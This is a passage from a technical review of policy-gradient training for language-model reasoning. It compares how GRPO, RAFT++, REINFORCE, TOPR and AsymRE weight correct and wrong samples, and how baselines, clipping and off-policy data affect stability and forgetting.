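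GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another such change. In large groups, it multiplies $\nabla_\theta p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 3.3 at both 10% and 90%. According to *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), Davis and Recht proved in 2025 that popular reinforcement learning algorithms with binary rewards all perform gradient ascent on some increasing function of $p$. The choice of function affects how much weight easy and hard prompts get, but not the direction of the gradient for any one prompt.

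### RAFT++ against GRPO

Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 problems. Their RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, which makes it better suited to several updates on the same samples. The scores are average accuracies over three benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

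| Method | Trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | correct samples | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct samples | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards ±1 | both | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | both | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | both | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Iterative DPO | both | 48.8 | – |

GRPO led RAFT++ by only 0.2 and 0.8 points. Methods with a negative gradient did not always do better than those without one. Iterative DPO did worse than plain RAFT on Qwen, and REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both models.

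The training curves differ more than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. RAFT++ also moved away from the starting model faster early on, and its entropy fell much more quickly. Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative samples preserve exploration, because a policy with low entropy rarely samples a different line of reasoning.

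The baseline identity suggests one reason for the late slowdown. If a model always solves a prompt, the expected update from its correct samples is zero, and each group of samples adds only noise that favours the solutions it happened to contain. GRPO gives such groups no weight, but RAFT++ keeps training on them, and they make up a growing share of its updates as accuracy rises.

### Why do experiments differ if the averages agree?

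The identity applies to the average of a single update on fresh samples without clipping. Training departs from these conditions in several ways, and Xiong and colleagues test some of these departures in their ablations.

One departure is noise from small groups. If all responses have gradients of similar length, the average squared weight measures how noisy an update is. For rewards of 0 and 1 it equals

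$$p(1-p) + (p-b)^2$$

| Training | Model right 10% of the time | Model right 63% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct samples only ($b=0$) | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Rewards ±1 ($b=0.5$) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average subtracted ($b=p$) | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Wrong samples only ($b=1$) | 0.90 | 0.37 |

All four rows have the same expected update. The update is less noisy when it is estimated from the rarer kind of sample, which means correct samples when the model usually fails and wrong samples when it usually succeeds. This may partly explain why REINFORCE with rewards of ±1 trailed RAFT++ on the weaker LLaMA model. Xiong and colleagues drew four responses per prompt in this comparison, so the comparison does not test the effect of group size.

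Repeated updates also make training slightly off-policy. Xiong and colleagues split each batch into mini-batches of 512 prompts, so by the second update the policy has changed since the responses were sampled. The gradients then no longer average exactly zero, and a baseline changes the expected update. PPO's probability ratio partly corrects for this. RAFT++ adds both the ratio and clipping to RAFT. Adding the ratio without clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so the correction seems to need clipping to be stable. RAFT++ and GRPO used the same training settings, which makes the comparison fair but cannot show whether the gap between them depends on reusing samples.

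Xiong and colleagues tested clipping more directly by raising its upper limit from the usual 20% to 28%. At 20%, training stops pushing up a token in a correct answer once its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 never reaches its limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. The limit therefore mainly restricts how much unlikely tokens in correct answers can gain. Raising it stabilised the entropy of RAFT++ on LLaMA and improved its reward late in training. So part of the entropy loss came from the clipping rule, and a developer can reduce that loss without adding wrong samples.

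To test normalisation, they started from REINFORCE with rewards of ±1 on LLaMA and changed it step by step. Removing prompts with only wrong answers improved the training reward the most, while removing prompts with only correct answers helped little. Once both kinds were removed, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong. REINFORCE with both kinds removed, called Reinforce-Rej, scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on LLaMA, about the same as GRPO.

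Prompts with only wrong answers could do harm. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, pushing down its answers achieves nothing on average, and a group of four answers adds only noise. Negative steps also have larger gradients when a response is less likely, so this noise doesn't fade as training continues.

One ablation doesn't fit this explanation well. The variant that subtracts the group's mean reward also gives zero weight to prompts whose answers are all wrong, but it did not improve the reward and moved the policy further from the starting model. In groups of four, its weights differ from GRPO's by at most about 15%, yet GRPO did well. Either training is very sensitive to small differences in weights, or the results vary more between runs than the curves suggest.

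Xiong and colleagues' published loss also averages over the tokens of each response, so the identity fails even on fresh samples. Each token in a correct 100-token answer gets twice the weight of a token in a correct 200-token answer. Training on correct samples therefore favours short correct answers, while training on wrong samples penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. The ablations do not isolate this effect.

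They also do not isolate the effect of the optimiser. Xiong and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. This largely removes a constant factor such as the three quarters above, but not differences in noise, because a noisier gradient has a larger running measure and so moves the parameter less in the average direction.

### Training on wrong answers only

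The most direct way to test negative gradients is to train on them alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight newly sampled responses per problem. One run used only the correct responses and another only the wrong ones. Endpoint probing similarly splits DPO's update into two halves, but DPO's responses come from a fixed dataset, so their gradients need not cancel.

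They measured pass@$k$ for up to 256 attempts, because accuracy on a single attempt can hide a loss of variety. For example, a model that solves each problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With 256 attempts, the first model solves almost every problem, while the second still solves only half.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
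|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong samples alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO, and did not reduce the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Training on correct samples alone reduced that share by 5.7 points, so the model could no longer solve some problems that the starting model had solved at least once. The AIME differences are weaker evidence because that competition has only 30 problems, and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

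Entropy on held-out problems showed the same pattern. It fell quickly when training used only correct samples, stayed near the starting model's level when training used only wrong samples, and lay in between for PPO and GRPO. PPO and GRPO also used a small KL penalty that the other two runs lacked, so they differ from those runs in more than the sign of the weights.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through the softmax rule, which does treat B differently in the two cases. But their two objectives, the total probability of correct answers and minus the total probability of wrong ones, differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. The rule for single samples can explain the results only together with noise, reused samples, clipping or averaging over tokens. In these runs, each batch of 1,024 prompts gave four mini-batches. The paper does not vary these factors separately.

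A second difference is when training stops. Once a model no longer makes mistakes on a problem, training on wrong samples has nothing left to correct there, while training on correct samples keeps reinforcing the solutions the model finds. This may be the simplest reason why the run trained on wrong samples kept producing varied solutions.

They also trained Qwen3-4B without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Training on wrong samples raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model reaches in thinking mode. GRPO reached 93.9%, but training on correct samples did not improve the model. The model already had the ability in this case, so training only had to stop it from choosing a worse way of answering.

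Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that performance declined noticeably when training on wrong samples continued for hundreds of gradient steps, and that they used only Qwen models.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the experiment on three models. (These are not the Tang and colleagues who compared online and offline methods in 2024.) The reference method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO with the higher upper clipping limit.

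| Model | Correct samples only | Wrong samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reward rose, but less than with both | reward rose, but less than with both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning got worse | reasoning got worse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | reward fell, then recovered as the model learned to guess answers without reasoning | reward fluctuated, and the output eventually became garbled |

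Training on wrong samples matched DAPO over 32 attempts on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which partly confirms the earlier result, but it failed on the other two models. Tang and colleagues therefore think the benefit is limited to certain models. They also note that Zhu and colleagues used a simple training dataset.

If noise is the main problem, an easy dataset would favour training on wrong samples, because such training is least noisy when the model usually succeeds. The studies also differ in how many updates they make on each batch of samples. Tang and colleagues split batches of 512 into mini-batches of 32, which gives 16 updates per batch instead of four. Neither study tests whether the data, the model or the number of updates caused the disagreement.

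One would expect this garbled output after many purely negative steps. The model usually samples likely tokens, and lowering the probability of the most likely token raises the probability of all the others, including nonsensical ones. One such step does little harm, but the harm accumulates because no positive steps make the sensible tokens likely again.

Tang and colleagues also counted word sequences. Training on wrong samples produced the most sequences that had never appeared before, which they interpret as discovery. Training on correct samples produced the most sequences that had appeared in earlier correct answers, which they interpret as sharpening. However, garbled text would also count as new, so this measure cannot be used to distinguish useful exploration from damage.

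### How much weight should wrong answers get?

If neither correct nor wrong samples are enough alone, we have to choose their relative weight. Zhu and colleagues proposed 0.1 for correct samples and −1 for wrong ones. By the identity, this is REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0.91 and a step 1.1 times as large. On MATH, the trained model reached 76.6% with one attempt, matching PPO, and 96.7% with 256, almost matching the starting model. Its performance also did not decline during long training, so even a small positive weight on correct samples seems to stabilize it.

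This result also held for the models on which training with wrong samples alone had failed. Tang and colleagues tested the same weighting on five reasoning benchmarks, and its average score was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher than DAPO's on all three models.

Tang and colleagues varied the weights given to correct and wrong samples when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and got the best results on validation problems when correct samples had half the weight of wrong ones. Doubling the weight of correct samples had much the same effect as halving the weight of wrong ones, so the ratio between the weights mattered more than their overall size. An optimiser that rescales its steps would produce this pattern.

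Such experiments change more than the balance of signs. If the weights $w^+$ and $w^-$ multiply rewards from which the mean has already been subtracted, the expected update for a prompt is

$$\big[w^+(1-p) + w^-p\big]\,\nabla_\theta p$$

With $w^+ = 1$ and $w^- = 2$, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time counts 1.9 times as much as it would under equal weights, and one that it solves 10% of the time counts 1.1 times as much. Giving more weight to wrong answers therefore also shifts weight towards easier prompts. Zhu and colleagues' weighting does not do this, because they apply it to the raw rewards.

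The sign of a weight does not determine what happens to entropy either. Tang and colleagues increased the weights of particular tokens and found opposite effects within each kind of sample:

| Tokens with increased weight | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|
| Likely tokens in correct answers | falls faster |
| Unlikely tokens in correct answers | rises |
| Likely tokens in wrong answers | rises |
| Unlikely tokens in wrong answers | falls |

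The last row resembles the squeezing effect. A3PO increases the weights in the two middle rows early in training, then gradually returns them to normal. Its average over the five benchmarks was 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO's. These gains come from the paper that proposes A3PO, but they fit the table better than they fit a rule that treats all wrong tokens alike.

Decugis and colleagues tested the balance between right and wrong answers on larger models and harder problems, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. In one set of runs, they kept GRPO's mean subtraction and multiplied only the weights of wrong answers by a constant. Reducing those weights made entropy collapse. Increasing them kept entropy high and brought fast early gains, but the reward later fell, success over 100 attempts dropped,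 and ordinary GRPO caught up.

They looked in the model's parameters for the cause of the later decline. When wrong answers had extra weight, up to 90% of the total change occurred in the output layer, and 78–96% of that layer's change lay along a single direction. They explain that correct solutions resemble each other internally, while failures differ in many ways. When training sums over many different failures, most of their individual effects cancel, leaving a shared direction that suppresses tokens unrelated to code. Moving in that direction helps at first, but further updates keep following it instead of teaching the model anything else.

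Their formula for entropy is less convincing. It contains a term proportional to the total weight of correct answers minus the total weight of wrong ones. Adding a constant to every weight can change this term, but on fresh samples it does not change the expected update, so it cannot affect entropy to first order. As printed, the term also has the wrong sign, because it would raise entropy when correct answers have more weight, the opposite of what they claim and observe. Their measurements do not depend on the formula. They support Zhu and colleagues' finding that extra weight on wrong answers preserves entropy, and also show that the model's success over many attempts declined despite high entropy.

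The best ratio was more extreme for medical questions without a single correct answer. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a continuous reward and counted responses above the group's mean as positive and those below it as negative. The best fixed weighting gave negative samples five times the weight of positive ones ($w^+=0.2$, $w^-=1$). It produced an overlap with reference answers of 0.337, compared with 0.301 for equal weights.

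The evidence for that ratio is weak. With $w^-$ fixed at 1, raising $w^+$ from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 changed the overlap from 0.327 to 0.263, 0.322 and 0.337. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between runs are large. The main comparison of ratios also reports only overlap and relevance to the reference answers, which were both part of the training reward. The results were different when a judge model rated answer quality. On one of the two datasets, the model trained on positive samples only scored 0.783, and the one trained on negative samples only scored 0.544.

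Two of the 2026 papers replace the fixed ratio with one that depends on entropy. Zeng and colleagues multiply the weight of positive samples by the ratio of current to initial entropy, so positive samples count for less as the policy narrows. Decugis and colleagues' FADE starts with equal weights and increases the weight of wrong answers only when entropy falls below a target of half its initial value. If entropy is 0.4 below the target, wrong answers count 1.67 times as much. FADE also concentrates on hard prompts early in training and relaxes this focus as the model improves.

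FADE reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting on the 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one. Removing its adjustment for wrong answers caused entropy to collapse, and the model lost variety without the focus on hard prompts. Entropy may be a poor guide for setting these weights, because it was not correlated with success over 100 attempts across Decugis and colleagues' runs.

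## Why are negative gradients unstable on old data, and what stabilises them?

Over the policy's own responses, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero, which is why a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. Responses from another policy $\mu$, such as an older copy of the model, break this rule. With independent logits, the average for the logit of response $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\partial\log\pi(y)}{\partial z_k}\right] = \mu(k)-\pi(k)$$

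and this is zero for every response only if the two policies are equal. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from all rewards therefore changes the expected update by $-b\,(\mu(k)-\pi(k))$. A positive baseline pushes the policy away from the one that wrote the data, and a negative baseline pulls it back.

### A push that never ends

Suppose that good responses earn +1 and bad ones −1, and that REINFORCE runs on old samples without any correction. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that the updates then maximise, on average,

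$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{bad}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The first sum can never exceed zero, but the second part can raise the objective without limit as the probability of even one bad response approaches zero.

An example with two possible responses to a prompt shows how this differs from on-policy training. The old policy generated the good response 40% of the time and the bad one 60%. The table gives the expected change in the bad response's logit for a step size of 1.

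| Current probability of the bad response | Fresh samples | Old samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
| 0.001 | −0.002 | −0.60 |

The first gradient step is the same for on-policy training and training on old data. On-policy training then samples the bad response less and less often, so the downward push on its probability weakens, but the old dataset contains that response as often as before, so the push continues. With two independent logits, this does no harm because only the good response is left. In a language model, the continued updates keep changing shared parameters long after the bad response has practically disappeared.

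Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. They then trained the model on these solutions in a single pass, without new samples, a baseline or a KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most outputs no longer contained an answer in the required form.

Subtracting the mean reward of the old data, as GRPO does, isn't enough to prevent such failures. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. The old policy generates them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the mean reward is 0.58. The expected logit changes at each step are −0.174, +0.132 and +0.042, however far the policy has moved. The second response ends up with all the probability because it was common in the data, although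 the third has a higher reward.

### Weakening the push as a response disappears

Several methods make the push on a bad response depend on how far its probability has already fallen. The table shows how much of the initial push remains. It assumes a one-token response and, for DPO and IPO, a preferred response whose probability doesn't change.

| Fall in log-probability | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
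| Uncorrected REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | −3 |
| PPO's clipping at 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE | 1 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 |

Of these, DPO is the slowest to stop pushing down the rejected response. When that response's log-probability falls by 20, it becomes 485 million times less likely, yet at β = 0.1 DPO's gradient weight is still about a quarter of its initial value. At a margin of 40, the weight is still 0.02. The same weight also multiplies the positive gradient, so a pair with a large margin contributes little to learning the preferred response, even if that margin grew through likelihood displacement.

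IPO increases the margin between the preferred and rejected responses up to a target, and reduces it if it exceeds that target. But the target is the same for every pair, whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better.

Clipping removes the gradient that lowers the probability of a token in a bad response once that probability has fallen by a fifth. This is safe, but the model can then learn little from an old dataset. In Le Roux and colleagues' GSM8K run, PPO soon stopped improving because most of the data had moved outside the clipping range.

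A more principled correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each update by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. Over samples from $\mu$, the average of $\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is again zero, so the baseline no longer changes the average update. But the ratios can make the updates very noisy. If each of a response's 200 tokens is 5% more likely under $\pi$ than under $\mu$, the ratio for the whole response is about 17,000, and a few such responses can dominate a batch.

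Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) uses the ratio only for bad responses and caps it at 1:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(y)\ge 0 \\ \min\!\big(\tfrac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\big) & \text{if } r(y)<0\end{cases}$$

Good responses therefore get the ordinary supervised update, which stays strong even when they are improbable. For a bad response that has become less likely than it was under $\mu$, the weighted gradient is proportional to $-\nabla\pi(y)$. Training then lowers its probability, which can't go below zero, instead of its log-probability, which can fall without limit. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this weight keeps the objective bounded, but that the objective becomes unbounded again if the weight on bad responses has any positive minimum.

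The push on any one bad response now fades as it would under fresh sampling. But unlike training on a fixed dataset, on-policy training also draws new bad responses to correct. The push can also fade quickly. If each token in a 200-token response has become 5% less likely, the response keeps only 0.004% of its push. TOPR also needs the probability that the old policy gave each response.

In the GSM8K experiment, DPO did better on old data than PPO or uncorrected REINFORCE, and TOPR did clearly better than DPO. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's single-attempt accuracy. Le Roux and colleagues also tested importance sampling without a cap. It reached the same accuracy at first, but its gradients kept growing, a problem masked by the usual limit on gradient size. When they relaxed that limit and used data with 60% wrong answers, TOPR still improved the model, while uncapped importance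 sampling raised the share of invalid solutions from the starting model's 12% to 31%.

### Lowering the baseline

A simpler remedy leaves out probability ratios altogether and subtracts slightly less than the mean reward. For a group with mean $\bar r$, lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to every response's weight:

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r+\delta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i) = \sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i) \;+\; \delta\sum_i\nabla\log\pi(y_i)$$

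The last term is supervised learning on all the old responses, good and bad. Yao and colleagues point out that with many samples it acts as a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, which keeps the policy $\pi$ near $\mu$, the policy that generated the data.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) proposed this method, AsymRE, in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a model can learn less from another policy's failures, which it might never have produced itself. They write the baseline as $\bar r+\delta V$ and advise a $\delta V$ of about −0.1, which is $\delta = 0.1$ in the formula above. This notation has caused confusion. Decugis and colleagues describe AsymRE as a bias towards negative samples and credit Arnal and colleagues with recommending a shift of +0.01 instead of −0.1. A positive shift would raise the baseline, which made Arnal and colleagues'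 models collapse.

For independent logits and unlimited data from $\mu$, Arnal and colleagues prove that training with a lowered baseline ends at

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\;\mu(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r+\delta)-\tau\big)}{\delta}$$

where $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Applied to Yao and colleagues' three responses, the theorem gives the policies in this table. The last column repeats the whole procedure with new data from each resulting policy and counts the rounds until the best response is the likeliest.

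| Shift δ | Reward 0 | Reward 0.8 | Reward 1 | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 0.58 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 10 |

With a small shift, the probability of the best response falls to zero in the first round, so later rounds can't sample it. A very large shift keeps the best response but slows progress, because the model mostly imitates the old data. Arnal and colleagues prove that with a lowered baseline, no round reduces the average reward, and that the baseline may have to be well below the mean for the process to end at the best response. In this example, the shift has to exceed 0.18.

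The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 100 responses and a mean reward of 0.54. Repeated rounds ended with worse policies at baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 than at baselines of 0.5 or less. When the baseline was at or above the exact mean, the policy became stuck on a single response.

Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, with eight responses per problem and rewards of ±1. They sampled the responses from a copy of the model that they updated only every 250 training steps. Below the critical point of $\delta V=0$, accuracy generally improved as the baseline approached the mean. At or above that point, accuracy on both training and test problems collapsed, sooner for higher baselines. In a separate test on Llama 8B, all seven runs that used the exact mean as the baseline collapsed, while lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable.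 On a problem that the model solves half the time, this shift only changes the weights from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −0.9. AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO with the same stale samples and reached higher accuracy, though they call for larger experiments before drawing firm conclusions.

The theorem protects a language model less than these results may suggest. As Le Roux and colleagues point out, a baseline guarantees a bounded objective only if it is no higher than the lowest reward, and then bad responses no longer get any negative weight. If the baseline is lowered less than that, the logit of a sufficiently bad response still falls forever. The policy still converges in Arnal and colleagues' proof because all logits are independent, so a response with almost no probability can't affect the others. In a language model, the logits share parameters, which removes that protection. The theorem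 therefore doesn't guarantee the stable runs, which are evidence that the method works in those settings.

Le Roux and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice for TOPR. On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy was highest when correct answers carried about 10–20% of the total weight. In a GSM8K dataset with half its answers correct, the mean reward is 0, but giving correct answers that share of the weight requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8. The difference makes sense if tapering already keeps old negative samples from destabilising training. AsymRE has no taper, so its baseline has to provide stability as well.

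### The shift as pessimism

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which updates leave the best policy unchanged when the data come from elsewhere. Among the updates they consider, only two routes are possible. One is importance sampling over whole responses, with the noise already described. The other includes the KL penalty in each response's reward:

$$R(y) = r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

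The formula behind DPO implies that $R(y)$ equals $\beta\log Z$ for every response when $\pi=\pi^*$. Subtracting the group's mean of $R$ then gives every response a weight of zero, whichever policy wrote it, so training can stop. Away from the optimum, the penalty counteracts excessive suppression. For example, at β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 1 below the group's average has a weight of zero once its log-ratio to the reference model is 10 below average. The target margin is finite, as in IPO, but here it grows with the difference in reward.

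As with DPO, this fixes only the relative probabilities of responses in the data. Cao and colleagues show that the method therefore needs data that cover every policy it might choose. A lowered baseline relaxes this requirement, because the added supervised term favours responses in the data. They interpret the lowered baseline as a form of pessimism. Under their assumptions, training with it is equivalent to choosing the best policy for the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. Such a reward function can give very low rewards to responses that the data hardly cover. The guarantee then compares the trained policy with any policy that the data cover.

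A test of the theory used a small decision tree with six binary choices, where one option always earns +1 and the other −1. The old policy chose the better option 97% of the time and supplied 1,024 paths through the tree. The table shows the median shortfall from the best possible objective value (4.35) and the average number of steps, out of six, at which the trained policy took an action that never appeared in the data.

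| Training | Shortfall | Steps outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean, δ = 0 | 1.366 | 0.853 |
| δ = 0.0039 | 0.0027 | 0.0033 |
| δ = 0.0387, the value from the theory | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| δ = 0.309 | 0.0041 | 0.00003 |
| Imitation of the old data only | 0.0574 | 0 |

Even a tenth of the recommended shift reduced the shortfall about 500-fold. More data did not remove the need for the shift. When the old policy almost never took the worse option, the unshifted method still fell short by about 1.5 with eight million paths, because many different policies fitted the observed paths equally well.

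Pessimism hurts performance if the best policy needs actions that the data lack. With a stronger KL penalty, the optimal policy chose the worse option 22% of the time, but that option made up 1% of the data. The shift then reduced the shortfall only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.769.

These results only partly explain AsymRE's stability. The analysis depends on a KL term that Arnal and colleagues did not use in training. The proof also assumes that certain mixtures of the available policies are themselves available. Cao and colleagues, who did not test language models, acknowledge that this assumption may fail for models that generate text token by token.

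### Asynchronous training

Developers often train on old samples to save time. A coding or web-browsing task can take minutes or hours to score, and processors sit idle if training waits for the result. Asynchronous systems let one group of processors generate responses while another trains on earlier ones, so most samples are a few updates old.

Yao and colleagues simulated delays between generating responses and training on them, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. In one setting, they updated the sampling model only every 16 steps and added a lag of 8 steps before training. Plain REINFORCE collapsed. GRPO was stable, and removing its probability ratio while keeping the clipping rule made almost no difference, so clipping prevented the collapse. The usual 20% limits on changes in a token's probability were stricter than necessary. Allowing the probability to fall by up to 60% or rise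 to as much as triple before clipping sped up learning without loss of stability, except when all the data came from the starting model.

This suggests that clipping doesn't always make old data useless, but the two sets of experiments differ in how old their data was. Yao and colleagues' asynchronous runs kept receiving newer samples, whereas Le Roux and colleagues' PPO run had only the original ones. Yao and colleagues also found a trade-off between speed and stability in a fully offline test.

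*ASymPO* (2026) describes one cause of the instability, which is that responses whose weights sum to zero can still contribute unequally to the loss. A response's contribution is its weight times its average negative log-probability per token. Suppose one correct and one wrong answer have weights of +0.5 and −0.5, and both have an average of 0.4 when sampled. Each contributes 0.2 in size. If later updates change the averages to 0.3 for the correct answer and 1.2 for the wrong one, the contributions become 0.15 and 0.6, and the wrong answer dominates. Clipping against the sampler's probabilities normally limits this drift, but the paper addresses systems where those probabilities are unavailable.

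*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) keeps importance sampling and chooses the baseline to reduce its noise. With $w_i$ for the ratio and $g_i$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, the least noisy baseline is

$$b^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}$$

The baseline therefore gives the most weight to responses with large ratios and large gradients. It equals the ordinary group mean when the samples are fresh and their gradients have equal length. Unlike AsymRE's shift, it is meant to leave the expected update unchanged, but it does so only if the ratios fully correct for the age of the data.

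The benefit of lowering the baseline also varies between tasks. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares AsymRE with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks in an off-policy setting. AsymRE had the higher average, 48.4 against 46.4, and scored 79.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 70.2% for GRPO. But it scored lower than GRPO on three competition benchmarks, including AIME 2025, where it scored 14.2% against 18.5%.

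### When to discard the bad responses

Discarding bad responses is the safer choice when a model needs many updates on a fixed dataset and the developer has neither the old policy's probabilities nor another limit on the negative gradient. Training then becomes ordinary supervised learning, whose objective can't diverge. Discarding is most justified for responses from a different model, since many of its mistakes may already be improbable under the policy. A developer can also discard only some of the bad responses. Yao and colleagues did this and subtracted the mean reward of the responses they kept. On GSM8K, this worked about as well as clipping with the wider limits, on both fresh and old samples.

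Le Roux and colleagues found that, on GSM8K, training on correct answers alone was stable but ended at substantially lower accuracy than training on all the answers with TOPR. The difference came mainly from hard questions, where the TOPR model was less likely to produce few or no correct answers across its attempts. Correct answers to such questions are rare, so discarding the wrong ones leaves little to train on. Discarding them also keeps the policy closer to the old correct answers, and the developer has to collect new samples sooner to make further progress.

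With a taper in place, discarding correct answers rather than wrong ones can even improve accuracy. Over several rounds on GSM8K, Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. The model reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% when they sampled solutions uniformly. The approach worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, when the model still had few correct solutions to learn from.

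## What happens to behaviour the training did not target?

Preference training changes parameters that the model also uses for everything else it does. The model may therefore lose older skills, get worse after its quality peaks, or remain capable of an unwanted behaviour that it no longer shows.

### Forgetting with and without fresh samples

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of existing abilities while a model learns something new. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised learning with GRPO, which rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For supervised learning, they used mathematics and chemistry answers generated by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They measured the language model's forgetting with six benchmarks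 of other abilities, such as common sense and programming.

Models that learn more of a new task usually also forget more, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models' other abilities hardly changed with GRPO but fell substantially with supervised learning, most sharply for mathematics.

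GRPO differs from supervised learning in both its sampling and its negative gradient. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues therefore added two methods, each of which changes only one of these.

| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline** | supervised learning: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |
| **On-policy** | REINFORCE, rewards 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |

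On-policy sampling accounts for the difference, and the negative gradient has little effect. The baseline identity predicts this for the two on-policy methods. The offline comparison is weaker evidence about DPO because it used SimPO, which has no reference model, and took its rejected responses from an external model's wrong answers. All four results come from one task and one small model, but they are still evidence against the claim, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to Lai and colleagues (2025), that negative examples explain reinforcement learning's advantage.

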